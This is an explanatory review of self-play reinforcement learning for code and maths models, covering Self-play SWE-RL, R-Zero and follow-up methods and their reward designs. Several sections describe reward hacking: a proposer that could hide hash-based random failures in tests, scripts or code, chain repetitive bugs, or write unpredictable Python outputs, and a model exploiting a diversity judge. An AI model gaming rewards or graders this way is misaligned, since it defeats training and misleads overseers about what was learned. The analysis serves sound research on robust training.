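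Self-play SWE-RL uses one model as both proposer and solver. The proposer gets a copy of a real code repository with its dependencies installed, but no list of tests and no instructions for running them. It has to work these out, then break the code for the solver to repair. Both roles can run commands and edit files.

### What the proposer submits

A submission has five parts:

- a patch (a file that lists changes) that puts the bug into the code
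- a second patch that deletes or weakens tests, so that the remaining ones no longer catch the bug
- a list of the test files that count
- a script that runs them
- a program that turns their output into a list of passes and failures

The second patch also serves as the task description. The solver starts from the broken code with the weakened tests, and its prompt shows the second patch in reverse, which restores the original tests. In one example, the proposer weakened a forecasting library's test by removing the starting values passed to the forecasting model. The reversed patch restores those values, so the solver can infer that the repaired code has to accept them.

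Wei and colleagues blocked two shortcuts for the solver. The system restores the original test files before it grades a repair, so editing them doesn't help, and it deletes the repository's history, where the solver could have looked up the original code. But the solver still sees every test that defines the bug, so it could write code that satisfies only those tests. The researchers didn't observe this, but they recommend hiding some tests in future.

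### Inverse mutation testing

Before the solver sees a bug, the system runs several checks on the submission. The test files must exist in the original repository, and enough tests must pass on the original code. The first patch must change a minimum number of files and make a minimum number of tests fail. The second patch must hide some of those failures.

The last check is *inverse mutation testing*. In ordinary mutation testing, a programmer makes small changes to correct code to see whether the tests fail. The inverse version uses the tests to evaluate the changes. It starts from the fully broken code, restores one changed file at a time, and reruns the tests. If restoring a file doesn't make at least one failing test pass, the system rejects the submission.

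This check stops a proposer from padding a small bug with irrelevant edits to other files. A similar check would have caught the empty wrappers in Absolute Zero, since removing the wrapper changes nothing. But the check can also reject real faults. Suppose a patch changes three files, test A uses only the first, and test B uses the first and second.

| Changed file | What the patch did | Result of restoring only this file | Does the file pass? |
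|---|---|---|---|
| First | Broke a function | Test A passes again | Yes |
| Second | Broke a function | Test B still fails, because the first file is still broken | No |
| Third | Renamed a variable | No test changes | No |

The second file contains a fault, but no test fails because of that file alone. The check therefore favours several unrelated bugs over one bug whose parts interact, although the latter is probably better practice.

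### Bugs from failed repairs

Removing code is an easy way to make hard bugs, but the solver then mostly practises rebuilding missing pieces. Real bugs are usually in finished code. To get more bugs like these, when a repair fails, the system applies the failed patch on top of the original bug and gives the result to the solver as a new task, which the paper calls a *higher-order bug*. This task contains mistakes the model made while trying to write correct code, much as a programmer would. The system stops after one round, because further rounds would be more likely to repeat existing bugs.

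### Gains and ablations

Wei and colleagues trained an early 32-billion-parameter version of Code World Model for 150 steps. Its score rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731. Throughout training, it outscored a copy trained in the same repositories on issues and tests that people had written or curated. Both benchmarks describe issues in ordinary language, which the self-play tasks never did, so the gains carried over to a different kind of prompt.

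The researchers then changed parts of the system and tested each version on the two benchmarks combined. When they simply asked the proposer for bugs, it tended to make trivial one-line edits, such as changing a 0 to a 1, and this version did worst. Telling it to remove substantial pieces of code worked better. The best version alternated between removing code and undoing changes from the repository's history. These differences are small, though, and the researchers report evaluation noise of about 2 points on SWE-bench Verified.

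Training only the proposer made the model worse at repairs. Training only the solver, on a fixed set of bugs from earlier self-play runs, helped less than training both. The model seems to benefit from a supply of new bugs that changes as the model changes.

The difficulty reward contributed almost nothing to this. In another run, the proposer received +1 for any bug that passed the checks and −1 for any that failed, regardless of what the solver did, and the result was nearly as good. Wei and colleagues suspect that a single noisy solve rate gives the proposer too little information about what made a bug hard, and the arithmetic of the reward supports this explanation.

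### The best solve rate to aim at

The proposer's reward is a stretched version of the one in Absolute Zero:

- −1 if the submission fails a check
- −α if the solver always or never succeeds
- 1 − (1 + α)s otherwise

Here s is the observed solve rate and α is 0.8. The formula gives the highest reward to the hardest bugs that the solver fixes at least once. But making bugs almost impossible is risky, because the proposer gets the penalty if every attempt fails.

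Let p be the solver's true chance of fixing a bug, and G the number of attempts. The bottom line of the reward already gives −α when s = 1, so only s = 0 needs a correction. There the line would give 1, while the actual reward is −α, a difference of 1 + α. All G attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^G, and the average of s is p. The expected reward is therefore

R(p) = 1 − (1 + α)[p + (1 − p)^G].

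Setting the derivative to zero gives G(1 − p)^(G−1) = 1, so the best target is

p* = 1 − G^(−1/(G−1)).

For the eight attempts in Self-play SWE-RL, p* is about 0.26, calculated from the paper's reward. Wei and colleagues read a value of around 0.2 off a plot. The target doesn't depend on α, so it is the same for Absolute Zero's reward, where α is zero. It falls as the number of attempts increases, from 0.37 with four attempts to 0.17 with sixteen.

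| True solve rate | Reward if the system knew this rate exactly | Expected reward with eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.91 | −0.28 |
| 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The proposer would need to create many bugs to find this peak, because the reward for a single bug has a standard deviation of about 0.44 at the best target, while aiming at 26% instead of 50% raises the average reward by only 0.28.

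### How a proposer could always win

Wei and colleagues argue that a sufficiently intelligent proposer could keep the solver at the target rate forever while teaching it nothing. They describe two ways to do this.

If the proposer can write the tests, it can make the task fail at random. For example, a test that passes with probability 0.26 gives the solver a 26% success rate whatever it does. Requiring tests to give the same result every time doesn't prevent this, because a test can hash the text of the solver's code and pass only if the hash falls in a certain range. Any given repair then gets the same result on every run, even though results for different repairs are unrelated. The test can also include an exception for the original code, so that it meets the requirement to pass on the unbroken repository.

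Self-play SWE-RL uses only test files from the original repository, so the proposer can't add a test that fails at random. It could still put the random failure in the program itself and scramble the rest of the code enough that the solver can't find it. Inverse mutation testing would make this harder, because restoring a file that the proposer had only scrambled wouldn't make any test pass, so the proposer would have to hide a separate fault in each file. The proposer also writes the script that runs the tests and the program that reads their output, and it could hide a random failure in either.

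Absolute Zero is vulnerable to a simpler version of this problem because its solver can't run code. The string scrambler described earlier, which returns a number from 1 to 4, would pass the system's check. A solver that can only guess would be right 25% of the time, which is almost exactly the best success rate for the proposer.

Wei and colleagues note that even a superintelligent proposer may never find these strategies if it doesn't know that it is in such a game. But it may not need to know, because it could write a suitable bug by accident. For instance, a bug that makes a program depend on timing can cause tests to pass on some runs and fail on others. This could earn the proposer a high reward, and training would then make similar bugs more likely.

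A proposer with less freedom can keep setting the same kind of task and vary one narrow parameter to adjust its difficulty. Wei and colleagues call this the *tunnel-vision* strategy. For example, if the solver struggles with long multiplication, the proposer can add digits whenever the solver improves. In software, it can hide one type of bug under more and more layers of confusing code.

Chaining works the same way. The proposer can join several tasks of one familiar type so that the solver has to get all of them right. The table shows how many tasks bring the solve rate closest to the target if the solver's errors are independent.

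| Solver's success rate on each link | Number of links | Success rate on the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 | 26% |
| 90% | 13 | 25% |
| 95% | 26 | 26% |
| 99% | 135 | 26% |

Each time the solver halves its error rate, the proposer roughly doubles the chain's length and gets the same reward, without ever having to introduce a new skill. The solver becomes more reliable on the links, which has some value, and the chained maths problems in *Composition-RL* produced real gains, but those chains drew on thousands of different problems. A submission with thirteen unrelated bugs of the same type, each in its own file, would also pass inverse mutation testing.

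Maze-building systems can stall in a similar way. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) showed that once an agent's worst-case regret is as low as it can get, a regret-seeking adversary keeps choosing levels where regret can't fall any further. The agent may still have plenty to learn on other levels, but the adversary gains nothing by picking them. The paper's method keeps training the agent on those other levels.

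### Why zero-sum games escape the argument

In a symmetric zero-sum game such as Go (averaging over who moves first), no strategy can guarantee more than an even result, because the opponent could use it too. When one player finds a new trick, the other has a reason to find a counter. *Student of Games* (2021) explains that if both reach an equilibrium, each has a strategy that does not lose on average against any opponent. Learning may stop there, but by then both players have learned to get the best result that any strategy can guarantee.

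The rewards in Self-play SWE-RL don't cancel out in this way. The solver gets +1 for a successful repair and −1 for a failed one. If the solver never succeeds, both sides lose. If the proposer holds the solve rate at 26%, it gets its maximum of 0.37 per bug, while the solver averages −0.49 and cannot improve. Learning has stopped here too, even though the solver may still be a poor programmer.

Opposite rewards alone wouldn't solve the problem. Dennis and colleagues found that an adversary that earns exactly what the learner loses will wall off the goal of a maze, and *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) describes the same incentive in a system that builds practice websites. The learner's play in an impossible maze is technically optimal, since no other play would score better. This problem doesn't arise in Go because neither player can change the rules.

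The guarantee also doesn't hold in general with more than two players or when the rewards don't sum to a constant, as *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) points out. Even with two players, simple self-play can circle around an equilibrium. In that case, according to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), the average of the strategies converges but the latest strategy doesn't.

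### Real codebases and limited self-play

Because the proposer can always win in the long run, Wei and colleagues recommend not letting it train for that long. They propose keeping it close to its original instructions, so that it learns to pass the checks and roughly calibrate difficulty without reaching the tunnel-vision strategy. They also recommend giving it large and varied real data, such as all available code repositories.

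Their third recommendation is to keep exposing a model to human language when using self-play to improve its natural language, because two copies of a model can drift into a private language that works better for their game. The team had tried having the proposer write issue descriptions in English, but the descriptions copied the tests, made little sense, and converged on identical patterns.

The evidence for real codebases is encouraging but limited. Undoing historical changes gave the best results in the ablation. Variety also seems to matter, since a model trained on 23 repositories taken from the benchmarks did no better than one trained on a larger set of unrelated repositories.

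But a fixed collection of code can run out of useful bugs. Xiao, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Socratic-SWE*, reran Self-play SWE-RL on a nine-billion-parameter model. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 42.6% to 47.0% in three rounds, but the fourth and fifth rounds together added only one more point. Their own method, which aims new tasks at weaknesses seen in the solver's past attempts, levelled off later, at 52.0%. They blame the fixed set of repositories, which supplied increasingly redundant practice.

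Real code also does little to rule out the winning strategies. A proposer can chain thirteen similar bugs in a real repository as easily as in an invented one. Grounding the proposer in real code gives it a varied starting point, but it can still move away from that point.

Limiting self-play addresses the problem more directly, but it also limits the possible benefit. AlphaZero became superhuman because its designers could let it run. Wei and colleagues hope their approach will eventually lead to superintelligent software agents, and a method that has to stop before the proposer gets too good may not get them there. Their 150-step run doesn't test this, because training became unstable and the model began to produce gibberish when they tried to go further. They don't report that the proposer found either winning strategy. If the difficulty reward adds as little as their ablation suggests,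 leaving it out would lose little and serve as a safeguard, since a proposer that earns the same for every valid bug gains nothing by holding the solver at 26%.

### Anchored self-play

Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, studied what happens when the proposer can edit code in any way. They used short Python tasks and a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. To test whether the solver was learning to fix realistic bugs, they built a benchmark of 127 tasks, each with four broken versions. For one version, a person put a bug into correct code, and for another, a person edited a language model's failed solution. The other two were unedited incorrect solutions from two different models.

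During self-play, the bugs got harder for a fixed solver, and the solver got better at fixing the bugs of a fixed proposer. But the solver's success on the realistic bugs rose early in training and then fell, most of all on bugs that people had written or edited. Choi and colleagues conclude that the proposer had drifted towards bugs that break tests but don't resemble real mistakes. Using separate models for the two roles didn't prevent the drift, which suggests that the reward caused it.

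Each bug got four repair attempts, and the proposer earned the full reward for any mixture of successes and failures. Its expected reward was highest for bugs with a 50% solve rate, so it had no incentive to seek near-impossible ones. Changing the target rate is therefore unlikely to prevent drift.

Their remedy is to *anchor* both roles to a set of 900 reference bugs from the same four sources. The solver practises on reference bugs as well as new ones, and the proposer gets a small bonus when its edit resembles the reference edits. A separate model turns each edit into a list of numbers, which the system compares with those of the five closest reference edits to get a similarity score. The system then subtracts a running average from that score, so only edits that are more realistic than the proposer's usual output earn a bonus.

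The table shows the percentage of bugs that each version fixed in one attempt.

| Kind of bug | No training | Solver only, with reference bugs | Self-play | Anchored self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 58.3 | 58.3 | 63.7 | 65.0 |
| Human-edited | 30.8 | 30.7 | 31.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen's mistakes | 7.1 | 10.2 | 8.7 | 21.3 |
| gpt-oss's mistakes | 7.0 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 21.3 |
| Average | 25.8 | 27.9 | 29.1 | 36.1 |

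Each half of the method gave only a small gain alone. Adding reference bugs to the solver's practice raised the self-play average from 29.1% to 29.5%, and the similarity bonus by itself raised it from 29.1% to 30.9%. Anchoring helped with as few as 50 reference bugs.

A version that restricted the proposer to a fixed set of small code changes averaged 23.4%, below the untrained model. Such restrictions may block some shortcuts, but they can also remove most of the useful tasks.

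The size of anchoring's benefit is uncertain, because its advantage over ordinary self-play differs between the paper's two comparisons, at 7.0 points and 14.6 points. In one, ordinary self-play finished above the untrained model on all four kinds of bug, which seems to conflict with the reported decline. The researchers used validation tasks to choose which version of each model to test, so they may have picked one from before the decline. In the other, ordinary self-play scored only 31.7% on human-written bugs and 20.9% on average, perhaps because the researchers tested a later version.

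The reference bugs also came from the same sources as the test bugs. On DebugBench, a separate collection of 1,340 buggy Python programs, anchored self-play scored 60.3% and ordinary self-play 58.7%. Most of the improvement may therefore be specific to the kinds of bug in the reference set. That could still help a developer who knows which bugs matter, but the method again depends partly on collected examples, which self-play was supposed to avoid.

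### Adding a stronger model

A November 2026 follow-up, *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), found a more basic problem, that most self-made bugs gave the solver no gradient. Of 63 bugs with four repair attempts each, the solver failed every attempt on 47 and succeeded every time on 3, which left 13 with mixed results. If the proposer had hit its best target difficulty, the solver would have failed all four attempts on only about 16% of bugs, rather than 75%.

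Their own version of Self-play SWE-RL raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from 27.7% to 29.1% on SWE-Bench Pro, far less than the original gain of 7.8 points. But they started from only 101 issues, and comparable runs in their paper generated about 100 million tokens, while Wei and colleagues trained on roughly 2.5 billion. The rerun is therefore better evidence about small-scale self-play than about the original result.

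Liang and colleagues added a stronger model, the *teacher*, which doesn't train. It fixed 17 of the 47 bugs that the solver had failed to fix at least once in four attempts. If the solver always fails on a bug and the teacher succeeds at least half the time, the solver learns from the teacher's repairs. The solver then tries the bugs again and does reinforcement learning on those it fixes only some of the time and the teacher fixes more often. The proposer earns reward when its bug qualifies for either kind of training.

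This raised the score to 31.7%. Adding the teacher's repairs to ordinary self-play, without the new way of choosing bugs, gave 29.9%. Scores varied by more than a point between evaluation runs, so the difference is modest. Starting from 1,000 issues eventually raised the score to 33.3%, compared with 32.0% from 101, but lowered the score on a separate test of command-line tasks from 17.5% to 16.1%.

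Comparing the solver with a teacher resembles the regret estimate of Dennis and colleagues, and it should also weaken the fail-at-random strategy. A stronger model has no advantage on a coin toss, so the true gap between teacher and solver is zero. But with four attempts each, the teacher will often do better by luck. If each repair passed with probability one half, the bug would meet one of the two conditions about 35% of the time, before any retest. Raising the number of attempts from four each to eight increases the chance that such a bug qualifies for reinforcement learning from about 30% to about 40%, because ties become rarer and the rule accepts any difference, however small. Requiring a larger gap would exclude more of these random bugs, but also some useful bugs on which the teacher is only slightly better.

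## When the model also writes the answer key

A test suite provides some outside check on a bug the proposer created, even when the proposer helps choose the tests. Most maths questions written in English have no such check. If a model writes the questions and no person supplies the answers, a model has to supply them too.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, took them from the solver. R-Zero starts with two copies of one base model, a proposer and a solver, and no outside problems. Each round has four steps:

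1. The proposer writes maths questions. The solver answers each one ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label.
2. The proposer trains on the reward 1 − 2|a − 0.5|, where a is the share of answers that match the label. The system subtracts a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch.
3. The updated proposer writes 8,000 questions, and the system keeps those for which three to seven of the ten answers match the label.
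4. The solver trains on these, with a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise.

The reward peaks when half of the solver's answers match its most common answer. Huang and colleagues treat this fraction as the solve rate, but it only measures how consistent the solver's answers are. Even a solver that gets a question wrong every time will appear to get it right sometimes, because its most common answer counts as correct.

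A four-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on seven maths tests rose from 42.6% to 49.9% (49.1% in some of the paper's other tables). Its average on three general reasoning tests rose from 26.3% to 31.2%, although all the practice questions were about maths. With an untrained proposer, the maths average reached only 45.0%, so training the proposer accounted for about two-thirds of the maths gain, compared with about a third for an eight-billion-parameter model.

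The four-billion-parameter model peaked after three rounds and got sharply worse in the fourth, while a 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after the first.

### How the labels got worse

The questions did get harder. Measured against GPT-4o's answers, the solver from the first round got 59% of that round's questions right but only 47% of the third round's. The share of correct labels, measured the same way, fell from 79% in the first round to 69% in the second and 63% in the third. With Gemini as the judge, the shares were lower, at 71%, 56% and 49%, followed by 42% in the fourth round. Both checks show a steep decline in label accuracy, but the level depends on which check is used.

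Wrong labels don't fully explain the collapse. The smallest model began to decline when about 71% of its labels were correct, while the four-billion-parameter model was still improving at 49%. Huang and colleagues suggest that training only on self-made data also reduces variety and amplifies a model's biases. When one model both wrote and answered the questions, its labels were less accurate in every round than with separate models, and its score peaked after the first round. They suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

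### Hard questions and badly posed ones

A solver's answers to the same question may differ because the question is difficult or because it has no single answer. For example, suppose the proposer generates a question about how many posts a 100-metre fence needs, with one every 10 metres. The answer is 11 for a straight fence and 10 for a closed loop. The table compares this question with two clear ones, using invented answers.

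| Question | The solver's ten answers | Agreement | Proposer's reward | What the label rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and hard | Correct answer five times, five different mistakes | 0.5 | 1 | The correct answer |
| The fence | 11 five times, 10 four times, 9 once | 0.5 | 1 | One of two valid readings |
| Clear, with a tempting mistake | The same mistake five times, correct answer three times, two other mistakes | 0.5 | 1 | The mistake |

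All three earn the proposer the maximum reward, before any penalty for repetition, and all three enter the solver's training data. Only the first is good practice. The third is the most harmful because the solver's true solve rate is 0.3 and training will push it lower.

Huang and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that very low agreement often means an ambiguous question or an unreliable label. This is one reason for the three-to-seven filter, and removing the filter lowered the general reasoning average from 31.2% to 26.7%. But a question with two popular readings produces agreement near one half, in the middle of the range the filter accepts. Asking the solver for more answers would measure the split more precisely but wouldn't show what caused it.

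### Seven versions of the same loop

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied whether the reward or the choice of training data keeps self-play stable. They used a four-billion-parameter Qwen model and the output-prediction task from Absolute Zero, in which the solver predicts what a Python function returns. Unlike R-Zero's questions, these tasks have answers a computer can find, so the researchers could withhold the true answers from one part of the system at a time.

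They varied three things:

- **The solver's reward.** It is either 1 for matching the interpreter's output and 0 otherwise, or the share of the solver's 16 answers that agree with the one being scored.
- **The proposer's reward.** It is 1 minus the solve rate, measured against either the interpreter's output or the output that the proposer claimed for its own program.
- **The data gate.** When the gate is on, a program enters the training pool only if it runs successfully and gives the same output twice. When it is off, any response that the system can parse gets in.

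They ran the same seven combinations on a simplified version of the task, which uses a small language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. A valid expression always gives exactly one whole number. The gate for this version requires an expression to return a value on each of 25 test inputs, so it can't divide by zero on any of them.

The table shows the final accuracy in percent. Before training, the model scored about 14% on Python and 53% on the twin.

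| Data gate | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Python | Simplified twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 71 | 61 |
| On | True output | Agreement | 67 | 63 |
| On | Proposer's claim | Agreement | 67 | 60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.2 | 50 |
| Off | Proposer's claim | True output | 0.6 | 58 |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.2 | 38 |
| Off | Proposer's claim | Agreement | 0.7 | 18 |

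Every version learned with the gate on, and using true answers in the solver's reward added only four points on Python. Without the gate, every Python version collapsed, including the one that used true answers for both roles. The collapsed models also got worse at finding inputs and writing code.

### Two routes to collapse

**Rewarding agreement trains the solver to repeat its most common answer.** Suppose six of the 16 answers are the same mistake, four are correct and the other six are all different. Each answer's reward is the share of the 16 that match it, so the shared mistake earns 0.375, the correct answer 0.25 and each of the others 0.0625. The average is 0.23, so the update favours the shared mistake most. Once all 16 answers agree, they all earn 1 and GRPO has no gradient to change them.

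Pu and colleagues tracked the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy. Without the gate, the gap reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, meaning the solver almost always agreed with itself and was almost always wrong. With the gate, the gap stayed near zero when the proposer relied on its own claimed outputs. This is probably because different attempts can converge on the correct answer when a program has a definite output, whereas a broken program leaves the solver to settle on a convention.

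**The tasks stop having predictable answers.** On Python, even when the solver's reward used true outputs, the proposer began writing programs whose output depended on random hashing, the display of decimals or side effects. For example, a program can return the remainder when Python's hash of the word "cat" is divided by 4. Python normally randomises this hash each time it starts, so the solver can only guess, as with the random tests that Wei and colleagues described, and the proposer gets a reward of about 0.75. As written in the paper, the proposer's reward also lacks Absolute Zero's rule that a task nobody solves gets no reward, which further encourages unpredictable programs.

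The twin can't produce such programs, and solvers trained there with true-output rewards stayed close to their starting accuracy. Solvers rewarded for agreement still fell well below theirs, so unpredictable outputs can't fully explain their collapse.

Random outputs are a better explanation for why the Python solvers with true rewards stopped learning than for how far their accuracy fell. An uninformative reward might have left accuracy near 14%, but accuracy dropped below 1%. Something in training must have damaged an ability the model already had, and the paper doesn't identify what it was.

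### The better-informed proposer

When the gate was off and the solver was rewarded for agreement, the Python run collapsed faster if the proposer's reward used true outputs. Pu and colleagues call this the *Grounded Proposer Paradox*. Their explanation is that a proposer with access to true outputs writes cleaner programs, on which the solver's answers converge sooner. The solver isn't rewarded for being right, so it reaches a wrong consensus in fewer steps.

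The evidence for this is thin. Both Python runs ended near zero, so the paradox is only about how fast they collapsed, and the paper reports no repeat runs to show how much that speed varies by chance. On the twin, the better-informed proposer led to a less severe collapse (38% compared with 18%). The explanation also seems to conflict with the paper's claim that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks. If that claim is right, cleaner programs should slow the collapse. The same pair of rewards worked well with the gate on, so the result is not a reason to avoid a proposer that knows the answers.

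### Loosening the gate

The researchers then let a fixed share of the failing programs into the pool, using the version in which neither role's reward depends on true answers. Accuracy on output prediction was 67.4% with a strict gate. It dropped only slightly when they admitted 5% of failing programs (66.8%) or 20% (65.1%), but fell to 0.4% when they admitted 40%.

The training data showed trouble much earlier, with the gap between agreement and truth already up from 0.16 to 0.44 at 5%. An average over several kinds of test showed it later. At 40%, when the trained skill had vanished, that average was 32.9%, still slightly above its starting value of 31.3%, so someone who watched only the average would have missed the collapse.

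Waiting before loosening the gate didn't help. One run used a strict gate for 150 steps and then admitted 5% of failing programs. It scored about as well as the strict version until step 400, but by step 500 it scored 48.1%, while the strict version scored 68.6%. This is hard to reconcile with the run that admitted 5% from the start and lost almost nothing. Differences between individual runs may partly explain it.

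A strict gate also didn't keep the model improving indefinitely. The model learned quickly from new problems for about 160 steps, then more slowly from replayed ones until about step 440. Late in training, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool. Pu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the difficulty filter, since few proposals were still hard enough for the solver, and suggest occasionally adding outside tasks.

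Their wider conclusion, that the data gate matters more than the reward, rests on one small model, runs of up to 700 steps and tasks with a computable answer. "No reward is enough without the gate" is true of their Python runs. On the twin, however, true rewards alone prevented a collapse but didn't produce clear learning. The largest difficulty is applying the advice to a system like R-Zero, which has no interpreter to run its questions through. Its filter relies on the same ten answers that supply the label, so it can't detect a mistake that most of them share.

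### Old problems in new words

R-Zero's repetition penalty compares the wording of questions within one batch, so a proposer can avoid it by changing the story. For example, it can ask how many rabbits are on a farm that has 35 chickens and rabbits with 94 feet in total, then ask how many cars are in a car park that has 35 motorbikes and cars with 94 wheels in total. The two questions share few words, but they have the same equations and the same answer, 12. The proposer can also reuse an old question in a later round, because the penalty doesn't check earlier batches.

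*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that both happened. In its rerun of R-Zero, the share of new questions that GPT-4o judged equivalent to an earlier one rose from 71% to 84%. The four-billion-parameter model's maths average fell from 49.1% after three rounds to 42.9% after five, almost back to where it started.

R-Diverse uses a coding model to turn each question into a short program that solves it, with generic variable names replacing details such as chickens or cars. Another model converts the program into a list of numbers, so the system can compare how questions are solved. The proposer loses reward when a question is too close to the most similar past question or to past questions on average. Old questions also make up 30% of the solver's practice, to limit forgetting.

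With these changes, the score kept rising for five rounds and reached 52.6%. Without the memory of earlier rounds, it reached 49.6%, and without the comparison of solution programs, 50.5%. The questions still got harder despite the extra variety. But GPT-4o classified 53% of the final round's questions as repeats, and the labels still came from majority votes, which can be wrong even when the questions are varied. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the comparison needs problems that a short program can represent.

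*OCNR* (2026) similarly argues that the proposer drifts back to problems the solver has already learned, and its method rewards problems that are new to the solver. Measuring newness may also introduce shortcuts. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, a study of maths solutions, reports that common diversity measures mostly capture surface variation. It also reports that a model rewarded for variety, as judged by another language model, learned to exploit the judge.

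### Answers from documents

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) takes the answers from outside the model. The proposer reads a passage from one of 20,000 web documents and writes a question whose answer is in the text. The solver must answer without seeing the passage. From a passage about eclipses, an early proposer asked for the diameter of the Moon. A later one described an alien moon that exactly covers its star and asked for the distance to the star, which requires reasoning about proportions.

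On 11 tests, SPICE raised the average of the four-billion-parameter Qwen base model from 35.8% to 44.9%, compared with 39.5% for R-Zero. A more informative comparison is between SPICE with its documents, which averaged 43.9%, and SPICE without them, which averaged 40.7%. SPICE rewards its proposer most for problems that are solved 50% of the time. Replacing this reward with Absolute Zero's lowered the maths average from 50.6% to 48.2% and the general average from 35.0% to 30.8%. However, Chae and colleagues found that a 50% target slightly hurt Absolute Zero, so the best target seems to depend on the rest of the system.

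The exact margins are in some doubt because SPICE and the best competing method have identical published scores on seven of the 11 tests for an eight-billion-parameter OctoThinker model.

Documents make the answers more reliable, but the model can still make mistakes when it writes the question or picks out the answer. It can also write a question that makes sense only to someone who has read the passage. If that question has four answer options, a solver that guesses will be right 25% of the time, and SPICE's formula gives the proposer a reward of 0.82 out of 1 for that solve rate. A question about an obscure fact can therefore be rewarded like a well-chosen reasoning problem, as the string scrambler can in a programming task.

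### A few thousand human examples

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) adds a small amount of human data to R-Zero. Its method, R-Few, uses 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000 questions from the web. The proposer's prompt includes up to five of these questions as examples, and the solver trains on them alongside the questions the proposer writes.

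The table shows the average score on nine maths and general reasoning tests. The SPICE scores come from the SPICE paper and not from a rerun.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| SPICE | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| R-Few, 1% of the human data | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of the human data | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, all the human data | 54.3 | 56.0 |

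For the larger model, 5% of the data did about as well as all of it. The examples also kept the proposer from padding its questions. In R-Zero, the variety of two-word phrases fell by almost half within 50 steps and then recovered, but only because the questions had become very long. Yu and colleagues conclude that R-Zero's later questions were harder mainly because of their length. R-Few's questions also became harder but stayed about the same length.

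How the human data raised the scores is less clear. The solver trains on the human questions directly, so some of the gain may come from better practice material rather than a better proposer. With an untrained proposer, the larger model still averaged 68.0% on maths, about the same as full R-Zero (67.6%) and three points below full R-Few.

### A quality check before the difficulty reward

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Self-Play*, argue that a reward for medium difficulty alone invites a proposer to write badly posed or unsolvable tasks. Their proposer earns

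R = V × (1 − 2|s − 0.5|),

where s is the solve rate and V is 1 if the task passes a quality filter and 0 if it doesn't. As in Self-Guided Self-Play, the two factors multiply, so a faulty task earns nothing. The system also keeps it out of the solver's training pool.

The filter uses a library of *skills*, each a package of instructions, examples and executable checks for one type of task. The system adds and retires skills during training. In the experiments on tool use, where a model has to call the right software function with the right inputs, a task must have the correct format and pass its skill's checks, and the solver's most common answer must match the proposer's.

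That last condition also removes some good tasks. If the solver gives the correct answer three times in ten and the same wrong answer four times, the filter rejects the task, although practice should correct this kind of mistake. And because both roles start from the same model, they can share a mistake that the filter accepts. For logic puzzles, the researchers could use a program to check the answers.

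On tool use, Skill Self-Play raised a four-billion-parameter Qwen model from 60.2% to 66.7%, compared with 64.1% for self-play without skills. The largest gain was for an eight-billion-parameter Ministral model, from 20.7% to 63.6%, but that model initially failed to follow the required format, so much of the gain may come from learning to write valid calls. None of the main comparisons removes only the quality filter. The version without skills still filtered its tasks after writing them, so its lower score is better evidence of the value of the skills than of the filter.

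### Tasks that no program can check

All these remedies assume that a question has a right answer, even if nobody has written it down. Huang and colleagues say that R-Zero would be hard to apply to creative writing, dialogue and other tasks without clear criteria for correctness. Ten stories written from one prompt will all be different, so a majority vote can't select an answer.

Researchers have begun to work on such tasks anyway. *G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the proposer and solver. A judge's scores could be used to calculate a solve rate, but somebody has to decide which scores count as success. Suppose a judge marks stories out of 10, and the scores for a solver's stories on one prompt are normally distributed with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1. If the pass mark is 7, the solve rate is 50% and R-Zero's formula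 gives the proposer the full reward of 1. Raising the pass mark to 8 lowers the solve rate to 16% and the reward to 0.32, although the prompt, the stories and the judge are the same.

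## Rewarding tasks for progress on target problems

Changing a judge's pass mark changes a task's solve rate, but not what the solver learns from the task. A reward could instead depend on how much the solver improves after practising. Researchers proposed this for curious agents more than thirty years ago, because a reward for difficulty can lead an agent to keep observing random noise.

### Learning progress and the noisy TV

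In 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber designed an agent that tried to predict what it would observe next and earned reward in proportion to its prediction error. The assumption was that a large error meant there was something to learn. Schmidhuber's own account, *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), describes the correction that followed a year later, which was to reward the predictor's improvement. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write simple versions of the two rewards as

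error reward = e(before)

progress reward = e(before) − e(after)

where e is the prediction error before or after the predictor trains on the observation.

The usual example is a TV showing static. An agent rewarded for prediction error keeps watching it, because no predictor can learn static and the error stays high. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this in a maze with a TV that switched to a random channel when the agent acted. The TV drastically slowed learning, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

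The string scrambler is a noisy TV for a language model, because the difficulty reward stays high while true progress is zero.

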